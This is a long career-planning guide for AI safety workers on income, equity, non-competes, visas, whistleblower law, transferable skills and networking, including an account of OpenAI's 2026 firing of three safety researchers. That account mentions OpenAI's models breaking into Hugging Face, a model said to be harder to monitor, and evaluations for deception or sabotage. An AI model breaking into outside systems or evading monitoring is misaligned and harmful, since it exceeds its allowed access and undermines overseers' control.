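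Federal law exempts charities from federal unemployment tax and requires states to provide unemployment insurance only for those that employ four or more people in at least 20 weeks of the year. Some states also cover smaller charities, but in the others, employees of a three-person charity may have no unemployment benefits and may only discover this when they apply. A charity can also choose to repay the state for the benefits its former staff receive instead of paying regular contributions. Staff have the same rights either way, but a charity that chooses repayment gets the bill just as it runs out of money. Students who work for their own university are generally not covered, and neither are many postdocs on fellowship stipends.

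Unemployment payments are modest. California's maximum has been $450 a week for about two decades. Payments usually last up to 26 weeks, so they total at most $11,700. That would cover three more months for the researcher in the runway example, who spends $3,900 a month.

Losing the job can also mean losing the health plan. People whose employer had 20 or more employees can usually stay on its plan for up to 18 months if they pay the full premium. This right ends if the employer shuts the plan down, as a nonprofit will when it closes.

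Britain has two main benefits for people out of work. New Style Jobseeker's Allowance pays roughly £95 a week for up to six months to people who have recently paid enough National Insurance as employees. Universal Credit depends on household income and savings, and nobody with more than £16,000 in savings can get it. A person who has built a 12-month runway of £21,600 would have to spend about a quarter of it before qualifying for Universal Credit.

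### Equity that vests and shares that nobody can buy

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity that vests, meaning that employees earn the right to keep it gradually, commonly over four years. Many companies add a one-year "cliff", and employees who leave before then get none of it, though OpenAI dropped its waiting period for new hires in late 2025.

Suppose a researcher joins with an $800,000 equity grant that vests evenly over four years, with a one-year cliff. Resigning after 11 months would forfeit about $183,000 already worked for, a month before it vested. After 18 months, $300,000 has vested. The remaining $500,000 is pay for future work, but giving it up still makes quitting more expensive. If the shares triple in value, the remaining grant pays $600,000 for each further year of staying, which hardly any nonprofit could match. Leaving over a change of direction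 is therefore most expensive for researchers at the most successful companies, where such a change might matter most.

Vested equity can also be hard to turn into cash. Staff at a private company can usually sell only when the company organises a sale, and the company decides who may take part and how much they may sell. After a stock-market listing, staff commonly have to wait around six months before selling. Some private companies grant stock units that turn into shares only once the company lists or is sold, and these may expire before that happens.

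Many stock option plans give leavers only 90 days to buy their shares. Someone with 10,000 options at $5 each would need $50,000 in that time. If the shares are worth $50 each, that person may also owe tax on a paper gain of $450,000, with no way to sell the shares to pay it. Some plans offer a longer window, and a candidate can ask for one. Anyone leaving with options would benefit from seeing a tax adviser before their last day.

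### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been threatening to take vested equity from departing employees who refused to sign a separation agreement barring them from criticising the company for life. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity at stake at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo said it was most of his family's wealth.

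OpenAI gave way within days of the story's publication in May 2024. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would drop the provision. OpenAI then told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units and released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where those terms bound both sides. The following month it also agreed to let former employees join share sales on the same terms as current ones. This mattered because a company can put pressure on former employees by excluding them from every sale, even if it doesn't cancel their shares.

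Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter that June calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Another signatory, Saunders (2024), attached it to his testimony for the US Senate, where he said he had resigned because he'd lost faith that OpenAI would "make responsible decisions" on its own. OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline may help someone whose manager is the problem, but it does much less for someone who disagrees with the company's leaders. A group of senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and asked, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, whether OpenAI did the same.

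OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all still require former staff to keep technical and commercial information confidential, but they now differ more in what they have publicly promised. OpenAI has published a policy on raising concerns and says that ordinary leavers don't have to sign a non-disparagement clause. Anthropic had used such clauses in some separation agreements. It said in 2024 that it would not enforce them, and then committed to letting former staff raise safety concerns and disclose that a clause exists. Google DeepMind has made no comparably well-known promise. A company can change its standard agreement, so the version a leaver receives is the one to show a lawyer.

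### Non-competes and paid waiting periods

A non-compete clause bars someone from working for a competitor for a period after they leave. An unpaid non-compete lengthens the search for suitable work (m in the expected-loss formula). If the employer pays a salary throughout the period, the clause works more like severance.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, refuses to enforce nearly all non-competes for employees, including those signed in other states. Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma also ban most of them. Washington, DC, bans them only for people who earn less than roughly $160,000, which covers many policy researchers but few company engineers. Most other states allow non-competes that courts consider reasonable. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all non-competes nationally in 2024, but a court blocked the rule and the commission dropped its appeal in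 2025.

British courts enforce a non-compete only if it protects a legitimate business interest and lasts no longer than necessary. Some Google DeepMind staff in Britain reportedly have non-competes of six months or a year. British employers also use "garden leave", in which the worker stays at home on full pay during the notice period. In Germany a non-compete can last up to two years, and it binds the worker only if the employer pays at least half their former pay throughout.

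These clauses mostly restrict moves between AI companies. A safety charity that sells nothing is unlikely to count as a competitor, but a startup that sells safety tests might. Even in California, a former employee can't take confidential research to the next job. Someone with a non-compete who has a particular new employer in mind should get legal advice before resigning, because it is hard to predict whether a court would find the clause "reasonable".

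### Visas that end with the job

Visa rules may limit how much time a worker on an employer-sponsored visa has after leaving a job, regardless of savings. People in the US on several common work visas, including the H-1B for specialists and the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability, get a grace period of up to 60 days after the job ends, or until their permitted stay runs out if that is sooner. They can't work during it unless they get new permission, and the government can shorten it. The grace period usually starts after the last day for which the employer pays wages. Severance doesn't normally extend it, so a few more weeks on the payroll may be more useful than a larger lump sum. An immigration lawyer can advise on whether time on the payroll without any work delays the start of the grace period.

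On the same assumptions as before, including a median search of three months, only about 37% of people find a job within sixty days. A visa holder also needs an employer who is willing to sponsor them and files the paperwork before the deadline. H-1B workers can at least start as soon as the new employer files a valid petition, without waiting for approval.

Those who don't find a sponsor can apply for status as a visitor, a student or a spouse's dependant before the deadline. This may let them stay, but usually not work at first. Researchers with a strong record can apply for permanent residence without an employer, but the process is far too slow to begin after a dismissal, so it is a hedge to start while the job is going well.

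Universities and some nonprofit research organisations can sponsor H-1B workers outside the annual lottery, but someone who has only ever held that kind of H-1B usually has to enter the lottery to move to a company. In September 2025, a presidential proclamation required a $100,000 payment for many new H-1B petitions for people outside the US. The requirement lasts twelve months unless extended. Anyone thinking of leaving the country to wait for a new sponsor should first ask a lawyer whether that payment, or a replacement, would apply to them.

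Recent graduates working on a student visa may be unemployed for a total of 90 days, or 150 if they have the extension for science and technology graduates. Gaps before the first job count toward the total.

In Britain, the Home Office normally cuts a Skilled Worker's permission to stay to 60 days once the employer reports that the job has ended. The Global Talent visa isn't tied to an employer, and many AI researchers could qualify for it. Switching to it may help them more than another six months' savings.

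### The firings at OpenAI in October 2026

Three OpenAI safety staff lost their jobs with no useful warning in the autumn of 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

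News of the dismissals broke on 1 October. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak said that he was called to a meeting where the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

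A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Their accounts differ from person to person:

- Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. He said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. By the letter's account, board members and senior executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
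- Wang said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

Balesni called the firings "pretextual", meaning the stated reasons were a cover for the real one. All three denied being the source of a September press report about a new OpenAI model that was harder to monitor. They warned that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak.

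OpenAI denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns and attributed them to a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said that each case involved more than one violation and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside auditors and preserving the ability to monitor models.

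The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not named a document, a date or a rule, and the researchers have reason to describe their own conduct favorably. But the two sides may agree on more of the facts than it seems. Wang accepts that she opened an executive's email, and Balesni accepts that he shared edited materials. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. In those conditions, someone could break a rule in good faith, and a company that wanted to remove someone could easily find one they had broken.

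In an earlier dispute, in 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner later said his supposed leak was a planning document he had sent to outside researchers for comments. Sayidali and colleagues describe a third case, from January 2026, in which OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies.

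People whose work involves outside evaluators can protect themselves a little by getting written approval for whom they may talk to and what they may share, and by asking again when the project changes. They should also keep copies of their contract, equity statements and visa papers at home, since they may lose access to company systems within minutes. Copying confidential work files, however, could give the employer a genuine reason to dismiss them.

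### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people for certain reports. Whether a report is protected depends on who makes it, what it is about and who receives it.

| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers whose job includes managing serious safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
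| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of listed EU laws | Extended to the EU's AI Act in August 2026 |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Employees and many other workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, and dangers to health or safety | In force since 1999 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI company employees | "Substantial and specific" dangers and breaches of federal law | Not law as of August 2026 |

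SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The threshold is high, because the reported danger must come from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If the employee can show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An older California law also protects employees who report suspected breaches of any law to the government or to a manager.

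Neither law gives general protection for talking to the press or to a private body such as METR. If OpenAI fired Korbak for how he spoke to METR, he might have to show that he had also raised a covered danger inside the company or with the government, and that this contributed to his firing. Balesni's discussions with executives might count as internal reports, depending on what he told them. An employment lawyer would need to see the messages to judge either case.

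The EU directive protects more kinds of people, and once a worker shows that they made a report and suffered for it, the employer has to justify its action. It protects going public only in limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public or a failure by the authorities to act on an earlier report. It also requires a suspected breach of EU law, so a worry about something the AI Act permits may not qualify. British law covers dangers as well as breaches, and it applies from the first day in the job. A dismissed whistleblower can ask a tribunal to order that their pay continue until the case is decided, but must apply within seven days of the job ending.

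The US has no federal law written for AI workers. Sayidali and colleagues point out that most states, though not New York, protect only reports of illegal conduct, so an employee who warns that a legal but dangerous model is about to be released may have no protection. The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would also cover dangers that break no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it went to a committee. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes in December. At the start of August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, included only one enacted AI law, which deals with intimate images posted without consent.

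Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) say in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the original bill, if passed, might not cover evaluators whom a company contracts to test its models, or employees who report breaches of state AI law. They campaign for stronger protection, so they look hard for gaps, but the gap for contracted evaluators would matter to many people in AI safety, who often test models from outside the company.

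The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) contains a section against retaliation, but it would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The final wording would determine whether SB 53's protections survive.

Anyone who may need to report a danger should see a lawyer before contacting a journalist or an outside researcher. Federal law lets a person disclose a trade secret to a lawyer in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of the law, so asking for that advice doesn't necessarily break a confidentiality agreement.

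## Skills that employers outside the field will pay for

Savings and contract terms give a person time after a job ends. How soon they find work again and how much it pays depend largely on whether employers outside AI safety want their skills. In the expected-loss formula, marketable skills shorten the search (m) and reduce the lasting damage to pay (part of D). Economists have studied the effects of job loss for decades, but hardly any of the workers in their data did anything like AI safety. Their research is therefore a better guide to which kinds of skill keep their value than to how much a safety researcher would lose.

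### General and specific skills

The economist Gary Becker worked out the basic theory in the early 1960s. In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1994) calls training general if it is useful at many firms, and specific if it raises a worker's output more at the firm that provides it than elsewhere. A doctor who trains at one hospital can work at others, and a machinist who trains in the army can work for an aircraft manufacturer. Missile training has little civilian use, and knowing how one organisation works helps little at any other.

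Who pays for training depends on whether the skills are general or specific to the firm. A firm that teaches general skills must then pay the market wage for them or lose the worker, so it can't recover the cost. Workers therefore pay for general training themselves, by accepting lower wages while they learn. With specific training, the firm and the worker tend to share both the cost and the return. The worker then earns more than any other employer would offer, and loses that premium if the job ends.

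Specific skills bring some security, since an employer that has invested in them is slower to lay people off, especially if it expects the trouble to pass. But they protect safety researchers less than they protect a firm's engineers, because a charity whose grant has lapsed can't keep paying specialists, however valuable they are.

Whether a skill is specific also depends on how many employers compete for it. Becker points out that if one employer dominates a labour market, nearly everything it teaches its staff is specific, because they have nowhere else to use it. Alignment theory is close to this case. Although its mathematics is general, only a handful of organisations pay people to work on its problems. Testing AI models used to be almost as specific, but has become more general as ordinary companies put AI into their products and need to know whether it works.

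Becker's main exception was the US military, which paid for general training and then paid its skilled staff less than civilian employers would, so many of them left. When he wrote, more than 90% of US commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces. Safety fellowships and some charities are similar, because they train people for a mission and not for profit. Someone in such a programme can learn general skills at a funder's expense. Most other people should expect to learn them in their own time or accept a lower salary while they train.

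### How far the next job lies from the last

Most skills are neither fully general nor fully specific. A carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker can still use most of what they know, while one who becomes a baker can't. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, tried to measure the difference. They took the share of workers in each of 64 German occupations who performed each of 19 tasks, such as repairing, teaching or planning, and calculated a distance between every pair of occupations:

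distance = 1 − Σ(aⱼ × bⱼ) ÷ √(Σaⱼ² × Σbⱼ²)

Here aⱼ and bⱼ are the shares of workers in the two occupations who perform task j. The distance is 0 if both occupations use the same tasks in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no tasks in common. An example with three tasks and invented numbers shows how it works:

| Occupation | Writes code | Designs experiments | Briefs officials | Distance from model evaluation |
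|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | 90% | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 90% | 60% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Policy analysis | 10% | 30% | 90% | 0.37 |

Gathmann and Schönberg combined these distances with the job histories of more than 100,000 workers from social security records for 1975 to 2001. People who changed occupation usually moved to a closer one than they would have by chance, and university graduates made closer moves as they gained experience. To estimate how distance affects wages, the researchers studied workers who lost their jobs because a plant closed, since those workers had not chosen to leave. They calculated that a university graduate who loses a job after ten years in the same occupation takes a wage cut of about 12% if the next occupation is among the closest tenth of moves, and about 30% if it is among the most distant tenth. On a salary of $120,000,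 those cuts are about $14,400 and $36,000 a year.

These percentages are calculations from a statistical model, and the workers were all West German men. The true losses are probably larger, because the calculation leaves out the loss of a job that happened to suit the person well. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, studied people in Washington state who lost their jobs in the Great Recession, and attributed more than half of their wage losses to the end of a good match between worker and employer, which even someone with general skills can't take to the next job.

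Poletaev and Robinson found in *Human capital specificity* that the wage losses of displaced US workers were more closely tied to changes in the mix of skills they used than to changes of industry or job title. So a safety engineer who moves to a bank but still builds and tests machine-learning systems may lose less pay than one who stays in AI but moves into sales.

Task distance also misses how many other jobs a person's knowledge fits, which is important for specialists. Hernandez Martinez, Holter and Pinheiro (2022), in *The Hedgehog's Curse*, measured how heavily each occupation relies on a few of 33 areas of knowledge. Psychologists, for example, rely mainly on a few areas, while education administrators need moderate knowledge of many. After a job loss, workers whose knowledge was one standard deviation more concentrated lost an extra 3.7 percentage points of earnings a year in the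 US and 2 points in Norway. The extra loss in the US arose because specialists had fewer and worse-paid jobs to move to, and differences in task distance did not explain it. Specialising may still pay well while the job lasts, so this is a reason to keep the first area of knowledge and add a second.

### When changing occupation is expensive

*Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (Huckfeldt, 2022) uses survey data from 1968 to 1997 to track US workers for ten years after they lost a job.

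| | Initial fall in earnings | One year later | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to the same occupation | 21% | 6.4% below comparable workers | No clear difference |
| Changed occupation | 42% | Still well below | About 10% below |

The initial fall in earnings includes time without work, so part of it would count toward m rather than D in the expected-loss formula. People who changed occupation may also have differed from the others in ways that would have lowered their earnings anyway.

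Huckfeldt also used a larger survey, of nearly 25,000 people who had lost a full-time job and found another. Almost all the extra loss fell on those who moved to a lower-paying occupation. Among white male graduates who lost their jobs outside a recession, those who stayed in their occupation earned about 5% less than before, and those who moved down earned about 17% less. People who moved to a better-paid occupation did no worse than those who stayed.

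These studies measure lost pay, but many people at AI safety charities earn less than they could elsewhere. A researcher on $90,000 who becomes a software engineer on $160,000 gets a raise, so saleable skills mainly shorten the job search and do little to keep that person in safety work. The losses found by Gathmann and Schönberg and by Huckfeldt are a more realistic warning for policy researchers or theorists who would have to start again at a junior level.

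### Outside jobs for six kinds of safety work

Nobody seems to have measured how much the tasks in AI safety jobs differ from those in other jobs, or tracked where people go when they leave. The matches below are judgements based on what people in each role usually do.

| Safety work | Nearest outside jobs | What transfers | What an outside employer can't easily judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | AI testing engineer, data scientist | Designing tests, statistics, building software that runs thousands of trials | Whether a test for deception or sabotage was any good |
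| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | Machine-learning engineer, research engineer | Running and debugging large models, handling data | Whether a finding about a model's internals was important |
| Alignment theory | University lecturer, quantitative researcher, specialist in proving software correct | Proof, modelling, clear technical writing | Results in a vocabulary that only the field uses |
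| Security | Security engineer, cloud security specialist, penetration tester | Nearly everything | Experience with threats that come from the AI itself |
| Policy research | Legislative adviser, regulator, compliance or public affairs specialist | Reading and drafting law, briefing busy people | Whether private advice changed a decision |
| Operations | Operations, finance or personnel manager, programme manager | Budgets, hiring, contracts, running events | How much responsibility a job title at a ten-person charity involved |

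Security is the easiest of these to sell because banks, hospitals and software companies face many of the same attackers. Alignment theory is the hardest to sell. A theorist may be capable of quantitative research at a trading firm, but these firms usually test candidates on probability and programming, which the theorist might not have practised for years. A theorist could keep up one practical skill, or teach a university course each year, without becoming a different kind of researcher.

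Two people with the same title can have different fallback options. An interpretability researcher who builds software the whole team uses already does work close to an engineer's. A colleague who mostly chooses questions and interprets results may depend on others to run the experiments, and would find an engineering job harder to get. A record of the hours spent on each task in an ordinary week is a better guide to these options than the job description.

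Operations staff are probably more employable outside AI safety than they expect. Several interviewees in *AI safety is maturing*, an article about non-research jobs, suggested that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while the judgement and outside relationships these jobs require take years to build. If they are right, most of what makes someone a good operations manager is useful in other fields too. Those skills can still narrow with disuse, for instance if someone spends five years running events for the same community and never handles a commercial contract.

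### Having a skill and proving it

An outside employer will pay for a skill only if it believes the person has it. The 2026 interviews with people trying to enter AI safety and people who hire for it suggest how hard it can be to convince employers in a new field. Three organisations found credentials from outside the field hard to interpret, and nine candidates did not know which credentials the field valued. Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values that mostly tested familiarity with the community, such as its vocabulary and events. One candidate with ten years' experience in product work was advised to build something to show initiative, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. In response to the interviews, someone who had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government, said several people had told them that former officials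 were too rigid for AI safety, even though the job had often involved making decisions with little information.

All this concerns people moving into the field, but people leaving it probably face the same problem in reverse. A hospital recruiter is unlikely to know which safety fellowships are hard to get into, or that a forum post influenced how three AI companies test their models.

Recruiters also have good reasons to doubt résumés. One recruiter interviewed had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed, and others received applications that matched the job description too exactly to be believable. Another organisation gave candidates a trial period and found that some with impressive records in operations did surprisingly poorly. Evidence that a stranger can check is therefore more valuable than a well-written description.

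A peer-reviewed paper shows that specialists outside a researcher's organization examined the work and accepted it, but it doesn't show that the researcher can write reliable software. Public code is better evidence of that, especially if other people use it, report faults and get them fixed. A private repository or an internal report may have taken much more work, but the researcher usually can't show it to anyone. Anyone can read a forum post, and a good one shows clear thinking, but an outside employer may not know whether its readers were experts.

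Managers need evidence of scale and results, such as the size of their budget, how many people they hired and how many stayed, or an audit that found no problems. A policy researcher can point to published testimony or a consultation response the government cites. If the advice was private, a former official who received it may be willing to confirm how they used it.

Much of this evidence becomes hard to collect after the job ends. While still employed, people at AI companies can ask whether they may publish a shortened version of their work or release a tool without its confidential parts, and how they may describe a project in an interview. A departing manager may be glad to write a reference that states exactly what the person did. Personal recommendations from trusted colleagues often persuade safety employers more than any of these documents, but they matter less to an employer who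 doesn't know the colleague.

### Backup plans and the three-advertisement test

Career advice for people who want to do good has often been weak on backup plans. *Towards Better EA Career Advice*, a forum post from the late 2010s, argued that most people who follow such advice will end up on their backup plans because the jobs it recommends are so competitive. The best jobs are often unusual and hard to give general advice about, whereas thousands of people could use the same advice about backups. The post criticized 80,000 Hours for mentioning the need for a backup but giving hardly any concrete help in making one.

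In its reply, 80,000 Hours pointed to a planning tool that asked people for a less competitive "Plan B" and a "Plan Z" for recovering if a lot went wrong. Its examples of Plan Z included moving back in with parents, returning to last summer's job at a deli, and private tutoring. The critic answered that many people don't have these options, and that the deli might not hire them. 80,000 Hours also said that backups depend heavily on the individual and that, with a small staff, it preferred to focus on the most urgent skill shortages.

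Both sides had a point. No website can tell a particular person which employer would hire them, but advisers can show people how to find out. The exchange is several years old, and 80,000 Hours has since published much more practical advice, though most of it is about getting into AI safety rather than leaving it. People still need help finding out who would hire them, because someone who assumes "I could always go into industry" may be wrong.

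Three job advertisements are enough for a first check:

1. Choose three current advertisements from different employers outside AI safety. They should be for jobs that you would really accept, in places where you can legally work.
2. List the requirements and mark each one as met and provable, met but hard to prove, or not met.
3. Choose a next project that would close one gap, preferably one that appears in more than one advertisement and that you can close in your present job.

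Here is an example for an evaluation researcher. Advertisement A is for an AI testing engineer at a software company, B for a security engineer at a bank, and C for a senior data scientist at an insurer. The requirements are invented but typical.

| Requirement | Listed in | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Python and data processing | A, B, C | Met, with public code |
| Explaining results to non-specialists | A, B, C | Met, with a published report |
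| Statistical design of experiments | A, C | Met, but only in internal reports |
| Running software that customers depend on | A, B | Not met |
| Cloud security | B | Not met |
| Managing people | C | Not met |

The researcher can prove two of the four requirements for each job. The easiest improvement is to get permission to publish one of the internal studies, with enough detail for outsiders to check the statistics. That would raise the total for jobs A and C to three out of four, perhaps in a few weeks. Learning to run software for customers would also help with two of the jobs, but it can come later because it might take half a year.

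Even a cheap project is not always worth doing in one's own time. Suppose publishing the study takes 40 hours that the researcher values at $50 each, or $2,000, and shortens the next job search by a month that would have cost $5,000. At a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of needing a new job within three years is 45%, so the expected saving is about $2,250, barely more than the cost. The project is clearly worth doing if the researcher can do it during paid hours, which favours projects that the present employer wants anyway.

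The test is imperfect because employers often hire people who don't meet every requirement in an advertisement, and reject others who meet them all because another applicant was better. Advertisements also don't list how many people applied. Showing a résumé to someone who hires for that kind of job is more informative, and a real interview is better still. Requirements change quickly in technical work, so the test is worth repeating about once a year.

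### Skills that may gain value as AI automates work

Today's advertisements may be a poor guide to what employers will want in three years. In the interview with Qureshi, Todd named four kinds of skill that he expects to become more valuable as AI takes over more tasks:

- Skills that AI finds hard to automate fully, such as complex physical work, dealing with people, and judgement in messy situations.
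- Skills that make AI more useful, such as reviewing the code it writes.
- Skills that produce things people would buy much more of if they were cheaper, such as healthcare or software. Few people want a second tax return.
- Work that people value partly because a human does it, such as caring for someone.

In safety work, this favours deciding what to test, judging whether to believe the result, and persuading a reluctant organisation to act on it. The outlook is less encouraging for writing routine test code or summarising literature. Operations and policy jobs involve a lot of negotiation and personal trust, so they rank higher on this list than their lower pay might suggest.

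The four criteria can conflict. Demand for software may grow enormously, but writing it is one of the things AI does best. In May 2026 Todd described AI as very good at software tasks that take a person several hours. By December the strongest models could often complete tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Reviewers of AI-written code are valuable while AI still makes mistakes that need human attention, and nobody knows how long it will keep making them.

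Todd accepts that a skill can gain value for years and then lose it. Cash machines roughly halved the number of staff each US bank branch needed, but this made branches cheaper to open, and the total number of tellers kept rising for about 20 years. It fell only after people began to bank on their phones. He therefore recommends learning new skills as demand changes instead of looking for one permanently safe skill. He also warns against ignoring current pay. A student who could become a consultant has little reason to retrain as a plumber, because even if consultants' wages fall and plumbers' rise, it might be a long time before plumbers earn more.

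The long-run forecasts differ too much to plan around. Todd cites a model by the research group Epoch AI in which wages rise tenfold even after AI can do everything, then crash some years later once companies have fully adopted it. If 1% of tasks always needed a human, wages might keep rising. To hedge against losing a job in the next two or three years, it is more useful to ask which parts of the outside job AI already does well, and to choose a project that shows skill in the other parts.

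### The pull towards capabilities work

Many saleable technical skills also help make AI more powerful, and this is the biggest drawback of learning them. Companies pay well for people who can train large models efficiently, build simulated tasks for models to practise on, or make AI agents more reliable. People in the field call this capabilities work, and many in AI safety believe that faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. If they are right, a researcher who learns these skills as protection may add to the problem they joined the field to solve.

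Trying to impress outside employers could cause harm even if a researcher never changes jobs. The researcher might choose a project that makes models more capable over one that makes them easier to control, then publish a method that any company can use. An evaluation can also make models more capable if developers start training them to do well on it.

The usual reply is that safety work needs the same skills. Someone who can't run a large model can't test one properly, and a safety team without good engineers depends on the people it is supposed to check. Skilled labour also seems to be scarce. According to Qureshi's summary of the interview, METR has around 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two each quarter. A company that fails to hire one engineer will usually hire another, so one person taking a capabilities job speeds up AI by less than the work they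 do there. This is less true of people with rare skills, whom a company can't easily replace.

The reply is convincing about skills that a person uses in their safety work, but it doesn't justify a project that has little safety value and mainly serves to attract an AI company's recruiters. People usually have an alternative, because security, statistics, software testing, data engineering and management skills are all in demand outside the field and do less to advance AI. The choice of fallback job also matters, because using machine learning to detect fraud at a bank requires many of the same skills as building a more powerful general model but contributes much less to the race between AI companies.

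People who would refuse capabilities work should leave those jobs out of the three-advertisement test, since a job they would turn down gives them no protection. Ruling those jobs out also means saving more for a longer search. Suppose a researcher would get offers from capabilities teams and from other employers equally often, and would need three months on average to find work if they considered both. Considering only the other employers would double the average search to six months. At $3,900 a month, the extra three months would require another $11,700 in savings.

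## Outside networks and the right to return to an old job

A marketable skill shortens a job search only if the job seeker hears about suitable openings. Close colleagues are often little help, because they read the same newsletters and know the same hiring managers. Someone whose ten closest contacts all work on AI safety may hear about the same opening from all ten. A former classmate at an insurer knows of fewer AI jobs, but the job seeker won't have heard about most of them.

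### The LinkedIn experiments

In the late 1960s, the sociologist Mark Granovetter found that job seekers relied more on casual acquaintances, or "weak ties", than on close friends or family, as *The Strength of Weak Ties Between Open-Source Developers* (2024) recounts. Later research on social networks seemed to contradict him, because people more often ended up at the same employer as their close contacts. But such comparisons can mislead, since two close friends may join the same company just because they have similar skills.

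Karthik Rajkumar of LinkedIn and four colleagues avoided this problem by using experiments, reported in *Science* in 2022. In 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly assigned members to different versions of "People You May Know", the feature that suggests new contacts. Some versions produced more weak ties and others more strong ones. The experiments covered over 20 million people, who made about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could estimate what the extra ties caused.

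They measured the strength of a tie in two ways. One was how often the two people messaged each other, and the other was how far their networks overlapped:

strength = M ÷ (Dᵢ + Dⱼ − M − 2)

Here M is the number of contacts two people share, and Dᵢ and Dⱼ are each person's total contacts. Two people with 200 and 300 contacts who share ten have a tie strength of 10 ÷ 488, or about 0.02. The researchers counted a job move as coming through a tie when one person joined a company at least a year after the other was working there, and at least a year after the two had connected.

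Moderately weak ties helped most. The chance of a job move rose with the number of shared contacts up to about ten, then fell. When the researchers measured tie strength by messages instead, the weakest ties helped most and the strongest least. A plausible reason for the first pattern is that strangers have no reason to help and close colleagues have nothing new to pass on. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) finds a similar rise and fall in different networks, and links it to behaviour that people adopt only after encouragement from several contacts. Changing employer may be one such behaviour.

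Weak ties led to more job applications than strong ties in industries that use a lot of software, are suited to AI or allow remote work, while strong ties led to more in less digital industries. This comparison used applications because too little time had passed since the 2019 experiment to count job moves. The finding is encouraging for engineers and evaluators, whose outside jobs are mostly in digital industries, but less relevant to a policy researcher who hopes to work for a legislator.

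The experiments couldn't show whether a contact had mentioned the job, or whether the job was a good one. In the researchers' charts, the chance that any one new connection led to a job move stayed below half a percent. If each connection had an independent 0.3% chance, a hundred would give a 26% chance of at least one move. Accepting LinkedIn's suggestions takes almost no effort, but it can't replace knowing people well enough to ask them for help.

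### Old contacts

Most people already have more weak ties than they use. Levin, Walter and Murnighan (2011), in *Dormant Ties*, note that adults actively keep up at most one or two hundred of the thousands of relationships they form. They asked 224 executives on part-time business courses to reconnect with two people they had not communicated with for at least three years, one formerly close and one distant, and ask for advice on an important work project. The 129 who completed both surveys compared these conversations with ones they had had with current contacts.

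Formerly close contacts gave more useful advice than current close contacts and took less time to consult. Old contacts also offered more unexpected insights than current ones, by roughly half a standard deviation for close contacts and a full standard deviation for distant ones. People keep learning after they lose touch, and those who were once close still have much of their trust in each other.

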